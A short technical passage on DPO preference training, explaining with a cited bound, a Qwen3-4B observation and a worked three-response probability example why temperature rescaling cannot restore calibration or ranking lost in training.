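Rescaling also cannot change the order of a model's scores. The 10% of pairs that the model ranks wrongly stay wrong at every temperature. The lower bound that Wu, Bartlett and colleagues prove for weights that fit every label applies whatever the length of the weight vector, so rescaling such weights does not recover the accuracy that stopping earlier would have preserved. After DPO, Qwen3-4B's confidence was a worse guide to which of its maths answers were correct, and applying an increasing function to the confidence scores would not fix that.

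Raising the temperature also fails to restore probability that training has moved from the chosen response to responses outside the pairs. An example is the policy that gives 0.001 to the chosen response, 0.000001 to the rejected one and 0.998999 to a third that appears in no pair. Applying a temperature of 2 to whole responses raises the chosen one to only 3%, although it had 30% under the reference, and leaves the third at 97%. It also makes the rejected response about 1,000 times more likely. Higher temperatures bring the three closer to equal probability, but the chosen response stays less likely than the third at any temperature.
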